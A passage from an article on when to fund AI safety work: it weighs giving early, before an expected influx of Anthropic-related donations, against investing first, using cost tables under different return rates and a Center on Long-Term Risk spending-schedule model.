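Commenters objected that Kaufman was relying on a listing that might come late or never, and some recalled how confidently people had counted on FTX's money. The listing has since happened, but the grants could still come late or never. If they don't arrive, a charity that used Kaufman's money to hire permanent staff could run short of funds just when he has no savings left to help. Another commenter noted that if large donors foresee the wave of funding, they will spend sooner themselves, until giving early has no special advantage. Coefficient Giving did some of this in 2026, so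 the gain from giving early is probably smaller now than when Kaufman wrote.

Kaufman's argument also applies only to work that the new donors will want to fund, and he recognised that they may have other priorities. A group that campaigns to pause AI may be as short of money in 2028 as it is today, so a donor who wants to support it has less reason to hurry on account of Anthropic. For technical research, that reason to hurry starts to fade around autumn 2027, when the first large gifts could arrive.

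### The case for investing first

The LessWrong author who put 2026 donations at $1.6 billion agrees that donors are spending too little on nonprofits now. But the author expects more than $100 billion in present value to become available to AI safety, while funding its nonprofits until superintelligence would cost only about $7 billion. The author would invest the rest aggressively and spend it during an intelligence explosion, mainly on computing power.

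The $7 billion depends on investments doubling every year. With the author's spending path unchanged, the arrival date and a more ordinary return change the answer greatly:

| Years until superintelligence | Cost today if investments double every year | Cost today if they return 7% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.4 billion | $4.6 billion |
| 5 | $4.5 billion | $24 billion |
| 10 | $6.0 billion | $205 billion |

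With 7% returns over ten years, the cost would be twice the $100 billion that the author expects to be available. Investments are also more likely to double every year if AI is advancing quickly, in which case superintelligence is probably less than ten years away. The lower-cost column therefore goes with short horizons and the higher-cost column with long ones. A donor who invests on the assumption that $7 billion is enough could find after a slump that the cost has risen and their investments have lost value.

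A model in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* supports faster spending. It compares the best spending schedule with a constant one, labelled 2%+2%, for different median dates of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and levels of difficulty. In the medium-difficulty case, the best schedule does 39% better if the median date is 2030, but only 15% better if it is 2040 and 12% if it is 2050. Schedules that work well across many possible futures also spend faster. The organisation cautions that the model handles research by outsiders poorly, which matters most for long timelines, and that it keeps diminishing returns constant over time.

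Investing has another drawback that a rate of return doesn't measure. A donor who saves money until 2029 can't use it then to hire researchers with two years of experience unless someone recruited them by 2027. The money also can't buy a grantmaking team that has already learned from its mistakes. The LessWrong author accepts a version of this problem and warns that donors with large fortunes may drift from their aims, fall under other people's influence or wait too long.

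Advice for small and large donors can therefore differ. Someone with $200,000 for technical safety can give it all before autumn 2027 without straining any organisation's capacity. An Anthropic founder with $16 billion to give can't do that, and would have to invest most of it in any case. But founders could hire grantmakers and start making grants in 2027, mostly from cash until the lock-up lets them transfer more shares. Even if transformative AI doesn't arrive until the 2040s, they would gain very little by waiting to do this.
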